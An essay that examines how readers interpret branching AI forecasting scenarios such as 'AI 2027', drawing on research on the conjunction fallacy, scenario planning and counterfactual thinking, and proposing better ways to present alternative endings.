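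People who make a decision imagine alternatives to it differently from people who read about it. In *Postdecisional counterfactual thinking by actors and readers*, Girotto, Ferrante and colleagues report eight studies in which some participants read about a person who chose a problem and failed to solve it, while others made the same choice and failed themselves. Readers imagined a different choice of problem, while those who had failed themselves imagined changes to the problem's features. The researchers suggest that the two roles make different information available. They found that the difference was not due to self-esteem protection or other motives.

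A reader of the race ending may therefore think "if only the committee had voted the other way", while a committee member might think "if only the tests had been clearer" or "if only China had been further behind". The member's thoughts are about bundled differences, which are hard to see in a pair of endings. Failing a laboratory task is very different from voting on superintelligence, but the result gives writers a reason to ask people who have sat on such committees what they would have changed.

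Writers can make the same error because they also read their own stories. A writer looking for a branch point will easily think of a few people in a room making a choice, and readers looking for something to undo will find that choice already marked. If the writer and the readers agree that the choice was pivotal, their agreement is weak evidence, since the same habit of mind could have led them all to that conclusion.

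Telling readers about an alternative may also affect how they see the event. In one of four experiments in *The Bidirectional Relation Between Counterfactual Thinking and Closeness, Controllability, and Exceptionality* (Xie and Beck, 2022), 40 people learned whether or not a character had thought about what might have been. Those who learned that the character had such thoughts inferred that the event was more recent for the character, and the number of thoughts made no difference. The experiment shows that readers can draw conclusions from the mere presence of an alternative, but it was small and concerned closeness in time, so it doesn't show that a second ending makes readers think the outcome almost went the other way.

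### Why a detailed ending seems likely

Every detail a writer adds to an ending makes it less probable, because one more thing has to come true. Yet readers often feel that added detail makes an ending more probable. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, about events in the following year. One group estimated the probability that America and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability of both the same suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland.

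The invasion and suspension together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because the suspension has to happen in both cases. Yet the typical estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the two together. In a similar test, 245 students gave typical estimates of 2.2 per cent for a flood in North America that drowned more than a thousand people, and 3.1 per cent for a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood. Tversky and Kahneman published both results in 1983 as examples of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone.

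The invasion made the diplomatic break more believable by giving a reason for it, and motives have the same effect. In another test, students judged it more likely that a man under investigation had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed an employee at all. Endings in a branching scenario are full of reasons and motives. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* explains why outside researchers arrive, why the President merges the companies and why China prefers to bargain. Each explanation makes the story easier to follow, but an ending that needs all three events is less likely than one that needs only one of them.

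Tversky and Kahneman also pointed out that this favours plans that succeed. Success often comes through a single chain of likely steps, while failure can come in many ways that are each unlikely. A reader who examines any one step will expect it to work, so a happy ending reached through such a chain will tend to seem more likely than it is.

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even when people don't explain how it came about. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Asking students to explain the victory as well made no further difference. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a football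 team that had recently been champion. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict more wins.

Tetlock's experts, whose probabilities for the Cuban missile crisis added up to more than 100 per cent, made the same mistake about the future. In *Expert Political Judgment*, he described having political experts work through scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's account for Econlib (2006), their probabilities added up to about 100 per cent before the exercise, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent.

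Dividing all such estimates by 1.58 makes them consistent and turns a probability of 50 per cent into 32. But that assumes the exercise inflated every possibility equally, and Caplan reports that the experts mostly raised their estimates for things that didn't happen. The exercise most distorted the estimates of "foxes", Tetlock's name for open-minded forecasters who draw on many ideas, when they were working on their own subject. "Hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, dismissed the odd scenarios and so avoided much of the distortion. Foxes usually forecast better than hedgehogs, so expertise and an open mind don't protect readers from being misled by a vivid set of endings.

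### Do several scenarios make people less sure?

Scenario planners often defend their method as a cure for overconfidence. People asked for a range that will contain the answer nine times in ten usually give one that is much too narrow, and considering a few different futures might lead them to widen it. Schoemaker, whose 1993 experiments are among the best-known support for this idea, suggested that scenarios partly offset people's habit of ignoring unusual futures through another bias, the conjunction fallacy, which makes those futures seem likelier than they are.

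The experiments disagree about whether this works:

| Study | Participants | Where the scenarios came from | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoemaker | Business students | They wrote their own | Fell |
| Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) | Psychology students | Researchers supplied one or more | Rose |
| Phadnis and colleagues | Transport experts | Researchers supplied three or four | Didn't change on average |
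| Goodwin and colleagues, on contrast | Forecasters of demand and share prices | Researchers supplied one, or two opposites | Rose with the second |
| Goodwin and colleagues, on demand | Business students | Researchers supplied none or an opposed pair | Stayed too high |

Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, noticed that confidence fell in earlier studies where people wrote their own alternative scenarios and rose in those where researchers supplied them. They suggest that people may find their own scenarios more plausible and relevant. The studies also differed in other ways, so this explanation is promising but not established. If it is right, published scenarios are less likely to lower readers' confidence, because the readers didn't write them.

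Even a scenario people write themselves may have no effect on their predictions if they dislike it. Newby-Clark and colleagues had students describe how they would finish a piece of coursework in a best case, a worst case or a realistic case. The realistic stories looked much like the best cases. Students who wrote a worst case then predicted almost the same finishing time as everyone else, apparently because they found their own story implausible. Nobody expected to miss the deadline, but 20 per cent did, and 67 per cent finished later than they had predicted. People did take the pessimistic story into account when they predicted somebody else's finishing time.

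Researchers at an AI company who read a story in which the company's project goes wrong are in roughly the position of those students, and the public is in that of the observers. The two groups might therefore assign different odds to the same pair of endings. This guess extrapolates from coursework to catastrophe, but researchers could easily test it.

The most direct evidence about stories with a good and a bad ending comes from experiments that gave people two opposed scenarios. Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019), in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, asked people to forecast product demand and the level of a stock market index, supposing that a best or worst case came true. Some participants had seen only that scenario, while others had also seen its opposite. The opposite scenario shouldn't have mattered, because the forecast was about only one of them, but seeing it made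 best-case forecasts more optimistic and worst-case forecasts more pessimistic. It also made people more confident in their forecasts.

A happy ending and a disaster probably each look more extreme when readers see them side by side. Readers take the difference between the endings as the effect of the decision, so the contrast makes that effect look larger.

Another experiment shows how a pair of scenarios can interact with recent news. In Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal's *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (2019), 68 business students forecast next week's demand for six phones and tablets from graphs of the previous 20 weeks. The researchers had generated the graphs by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so 125 was always the best forecast. Students who saw only the graphs missed it by 16.9 units on average, compared with 10.7 for forecasting software.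 Those who also got a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario missed by 24.3, and those who got a strongly opposed pair missed by 23.4.

The students seem to have picked the scenario that agreed with the latest point on the graph and discounted the other. If demand had just risen, the optimistic scenario gave them a reason to expect it to stay high. The scenarios also didn't significantly reduce overconfidence. Only six of 408 estimates of how much demand varied were too high. Readers of an AI scenario may react similarly to the week's headlines, feeling that the world is in the slowdown ending after a company pauses and in the race ending after a rival releases a stronger model.

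The most realistic study used four scenarios like those corporate planners write. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, worked with American transport agencies choosing which roads, railways and ports to invest in for the next 30 years. Each expert read one scenario, discussed it with a group and judged every investment assuming that scenario would come true. Later that day, everyone watched videos of all the scenarios and heard how the other groups had voted.

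At one agency, average confidence was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after it, although 69.5 per cent of the individual judgements had changed. At another, the share of recommendations to invest fell from 80 to 73 per cent. Experts favoured an investment more after using a scenario in which it did well, and less after using one in which it did badly. After seeing several scenarios, they also preferred investments they could adapt later.

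The study had no control group because the agencies needed everyone's advice, so part of the change may have come from a day of discussion with colleagues. Still, the results suggest that scenarios can change what experts recommend without changing how sure they are. They also give a reason to worry about readers who finish only one ending, since each expert studied a single scenario and shifted their judgement toward it.

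### Does the last ending seem the most real?

In *Film Futures*, the film scholar David Bordwell analyses four films that tell several versions of the same events, including *Blind Chance* and *Run Lola Run*, and finds seven conventions in them. For example, each path is linear, so one moment decides everything and the story rarely branches again. The films also mark the fork clearly, such as by replaying the same run for a train. The paths share characters, use familiar storytelling devices such as deadlines, and have parallels that encourage viewers to compare them.

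The last two conventions concern the order of the paths. Later paths presuppose earlier ones, so *Blind Chance* spends 88 seconds on the first run for the train, 67 on the second and 59 on the third. The final path is "the least hypothetical one". Bordwell thinks viewers use the first version as a benchmark and treat the last as the finished draft, the one that "really" happened.

In *Run Lola Run*, Lola has to find 100,000 marks quickly to save her boyfriend. She dies in the first version and he dies in the second. In the third, both live and she has the money. She seems to have learned from the earlier attempts, although each version is supposed to be her first time living through the day. *Blind Chance* ends with an exploding plane, which explains the opening shot of the hero screaming, so his third life appears to be the one the film was about all along.

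Bordwell supports his claim that the last path seems the most real with the construction of the films, a comment by the director of *Run Lola Run* and his own sense of how viewers respond. The claim fits the finding that people remember the first and last items on a list best, but a viewer can remember an ending well without believing it. His claim remains a hypothesis about audiences, which a researcher could test by showing the same three paths in different orders and asking viewers which one happened.

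*AI 2027* lets readers choose which ending to read first. Comparing readers who chose different orders wouldn't fairly test the effect of order, because someone who clicks on the hopeful ending first may have been more hopeful to begin with. A website could fix this by assigning the order at random.

The conventions also help explain why a single fork feels natural. Bordwell argues that people can easily imagine two or three alternatives to what happened, but not 20 or 60, and that storytellers stay within that limit. A scenario that branches only once closely follows the conventions of film plots. Readers accept it because they know the form, but their familiarity is not evidence about whether the real future would depend on one event.

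### What two endings do that four don't

Neither Goodwin's teams nor Phadnis and colleagues compared two scenarios with four. Their results still suggest some differences.

Two opposed endings give the reader one comparison, and the contrast effect exaggerates the difference. The two endings also provide only one label for everything that differs. If they are titled "slowdown" and "race", then a treaty, a lie detector and an easy alignment problem all seem to come with the slowdown. With four endings, a writer can pair each choice with both good and bad luck, so the reader can see some of the luck change while the choice stays the same.

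When a scenario has three endings, readers may settle on the middle one as the sensible forecast, even if it is no more likely than the others. Goodwin and colleagues left a middle scenario out of their experiment about demand because they wanted to draw attention to the extremes.

Tetlock's exercises also show that splitting disaster into three vivid stories will probably make disaster as a whole seem more likely, even if the writer has no more evidence for it. Four endings are safer if two are good and two are bad, or if the writer says clearly that the number of each kind doesn't reflect the odds. Readers also have to avoid confusing the endings with one another. Phadnis and colleagues gave each expert several hours with one scenario before introducing the rest, but few readers of a website will give a story that much time.

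### How people read AI 2027

Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within a few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project's round-up of reactions to *AI 2027*, and 166,000 watched one long interview about it. Many others heard about it second-hand. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours retold the story for a large audience in a video. Its *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025) introduces the video as a sequence of events leading to a choice between slowing down and racing.

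Viewers watched about 35% of the video on average. If the branch came two-thirds of the way through, at most about half of them could have reached it (0.35 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 0.52). The rest would have seen none of the endings, only the shared storyline in which AI improves very fast.

Headlines shortened the scenario further. The *New York Times* published Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), a conversation with Kokotajlo, under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". That leaves out the branch and turns the year in the scenario's title into a date for the outcome. Later, when Kokotajlo's estimates had moved, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* correctly noted that humanity dies in "one possible ending", but the headline combined the timeline and the destruction, as if the destruction itself had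 been postponed.

In November 2025, "to prevent misunderstandings", the team added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 was only its most likely year. The median can easily be later. Suppose a forecaster gives 8 per cent to 2026, 15 to 2027, 13 to 2028, 11 to 2029 and 9 to 2030, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but it has an 85 per cent chance of being wrong. The median is 2030, when the running total first passes 50 per cent.

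The note came more than seven months after publication, when most of the early readers had gone. The title it was correcting also gave a single year rather than a range. Kokotajlo has said discussions persuaded him that the title should be short and include the number 27. That choice probably attracted attention, but it probably also caused some of the misunderstanding.

Some readers also took the slowdown ending as advice, although the front page says that the scenario "is not a recommendation or exhortation". Sergey, in *LessDoom*, broadly accepts the team's timelines and mentions its disclaimers about the slowdown ending, but still makes the pair of endings one of his two main criticisms. MIRI's essay instead treats the race ending as the only realistic one. Reading the slowdown as either advice or wishful thinking misses that both endings are conditional stories.

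The branching format partly causes this. If one ending kills everyone and the other doesn't, most readers will want the second and treat it as the recommended path, even if the writer says it isn't. The team thinks that slowing down is better but that many of the later choices in that ending are bad, which is too much to explain with two buttons.

Vice President JD Vance also read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look*, though 80,000 Hours says only that he "claims to have read the report". In May 2025 Douthat asked Vance whether America could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

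The committee members who want to continue make the same argument in the story. The argument was already common in Washington before the story existed, so the interview doesn't show that *AI 2027* changed his mind. His answer resembles those of the participants in Girotto's studies who had made the choice themselves. As someone who might have to make such a decision, he talks about the problem that comes with it, whereas readers of the scenario ask whether the committee should have voted differently.

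### Self-fulfilling prophecy

A forecast can help make itself true. Suppose two governments will each race if they think there is more than a 60 per cent chance that the other is racing. At first both put the chance at 50 per cent and hold back. Then officials in both capitals read a convincing story about an arms race and raise their estimates to 65 per cent, so both governments race and the story comes true.

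Kokotajlo's team expected this charge. In a footnote, which a commenter quoted in the discussion of *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, the team wrote that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of such an effect, and added, "We emphatically are not doing this". The team hopes that what it describes won't happen. The commenter also pointed out that Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety concerns.

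SE Gyges made a related criticism, that people tell compelling stories about powerful AI partly because the stories make good pitches to investors, and that well-meaning people can absorb these stories without noticing. In this view, Kokotajlo's departure shows that he disagrees with OpenAI about at least one serious matter, but not that he formed his other assumptions independently of the company.

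The footnote makes the team's intention clear, but the two governments in the example would race regardless. A warning can also help prevent the outcome it describes, as it would if the same officials read the race ending and agreed to verify that neither side is racing. Which effect is larger depends on whether readers remember the arms race in the shared storyline or the deaths at the end of one path, and nobody has measured that.

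*AI 2040* is more openly meant to influence events. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is good to recommend what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen. A recommendation succeeds if it comes true because people believed it. Mistaking the plan for a prediction would do a different kind of harm, because readers who think a verified slowdown is coming have less reason to work for one.

### Studies of readers

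No known survey or experiment has studied readers of *AI 2027* or *AI 2040*. All the evidence so far on how people interpreted the two scenarios comes from headlines, essays and interviews by an unusual group of readers.

The closest evidence comes from a live event about a book. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked 89 people the same questions about the risk if AI development went ahead unimpeded, before and after a Harvard talk and debate on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Afterwards, the median estimate of the chance that AI would kill or severely disempower humanity was 70 per cent. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, while 20 per cent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

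People who attend such an event are not typical, there was no comparison group, and one of the researchers had a stake in the result. Even so, the difference between newcomers and experts suggests that a scenario would change the views of people who had never thought about the subject more than those of the officials and engineers who would face the decision. The questions don't show whether anyone came to see one choice as more important than another.

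Stories seem to work partly by making a danger feel near. In two studies reported in *The As-If Machine* (2026), people used an AI system to help them write "what if" stories about how public policies might affect their own lives. The AI provided structure and physical detail, while participants added the first-person view and the emotion. Afterwards, distant risks felt closer to participants regardless of their views on AI, but their attitudes changed less reliably.

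Some participants questioned the causes in their stories. One found a 14-month wait for cancer treatment unbelievable. Others accepted that patients can wait a long time to see a specialist, but not that cuts in science funding would be the reason. They judged the outcome separately from whether the decision would cause it, as readers of a branching scenario need to do. So readers can make this distinction, at least when the story is about something they know.

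Giving people an early date for human-level AI seems to have little effect without a story. In a March 2024 survey experiment described by UC Merced, Menon and Zhang told some Americans that human-level AI could arrive within a few years and others that it was much further away. The first group wasn't significantly more alarmed and didn't demand new policies. *AI 2027* contains both an early date and a vivid story. If these results carry over to its readers, they felt the danger mostly because of the story.

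### The climate pathway that people took for a forecast

Climate scientists have a longer record of readers misunderstanding a set of futures. In 2011 they published four "representative concentration pathways" for greenhouse gases: RCP2.6, RCP4.5, RCP6.0 and RCP8.5. The number in each name is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. RCP8.5 was near the top of the range that earlier researchers had projected for a world without climate policy. It assumed a population of about 12 billion and enormous growth in coal use.

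Many scientists, journalists and officials nevertheless called it "business as usual". The mistake was easy to make because RCP8.5 was the only one of the four that modellers had built without any climate policy, so it seemed to show what would happen if governments did nothing. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that the label was misleading. RCP8.5 leads to warming of almost 5 degrees by the end of the century, and they thought about 3 degrees more likely under the policies of the time.

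Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 in the same year, pointing out that total emissions since 2005 had matched it to within 1 per cent. That is a good reason to use it for the next few decades, but the four pathways had hardly separated by then, so agreement over the first 15 years is weak evidence for a coal boom after 2050. Similarly, the accuracy of *AI 2027* for 2025 is weak evidence for its later predictions.

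The designers of the pathways had also warned against reading the difference between two of them as the effect of climate policy. Separate teams had built them on different assumptions about population and the economy. RCP8.5 had about three billion more people in 2100 than RCP2.6, so the difference between the two included the effect of those extra people.

Readers of *AI 2027* mistook the year its team considered most likely for a firm prediction, whereas readers of RCP8.5 mistook an extreme case for the expected one. In each case a technical paper or footnote contained the correction, but people repeated the scenario's short name without it.

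### Presenting the endings

Writers can most reliably help readers understand the odds by giving them as counts of people instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman told students about a health survey and asked what percentage of the men in it had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65 per cent of the students gave the second group a higher figure, even though every man in the second group is also in the first. When students were asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25 per cent made the mistake. This fell to 11 per cent when they first had to say how many of the 100 were over 55.

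A writer who is willing to give probabilities can state them as frequencies at the branch point: "Of 100 stories that begin like this one and in which the committee slows down, people stay in control in 38." The writer can then give the number for racing and say how many of the 38 include a treaty, so that readers see that the detailed ending is a small part of a larger group. To avoid totals like 158, the numbers for all the endings after one choice should add up to 100, with a line for everything the writer didn't describe.

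The name of an ending matters because it spreads more widely than the notes that explain it. Calling an ending "Slowdown" can lead readers to credit the choice with everything that follows. Adding "and the problem proves solvable" would show that luck also played a part. A title or headline that mentions a year could include a range, and the first lines of a summary could state whether the story is a forecast, a recommendation or a test of a plan.

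A writer could stop at the branch point, before showing any ending, and ask readers to write two sentences about what would happen after each choice. In the earlier studies, the people who became less confident were those who had written their own alternatives, and the participants in *The As-If Machine* supplied much of their stories themselves. Readers who have written their own continuation may also notice more easily where the published one depends on luck.

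Adding an ending in which the recommended choice goes badly should weaken the contrast between the choices, though this is inferred from the experiments on forecasters and might not hold. Readers might blame the bad outcome on the choice, since slowing down is a deliberate change from what the company was already doing. The writer would have to show what went wrong and whether racing would have avoided it.

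Publishers could test these changes by randomly showing some visitors the usual two endings and others the same endings with the luck swapped, then asking everyone how likely a good outcome is after each choice. With about 1,600 readers in each group, they would have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points in the share who call the vote decisive. *AI 2027* had many times that number of visitors in its first weeks.
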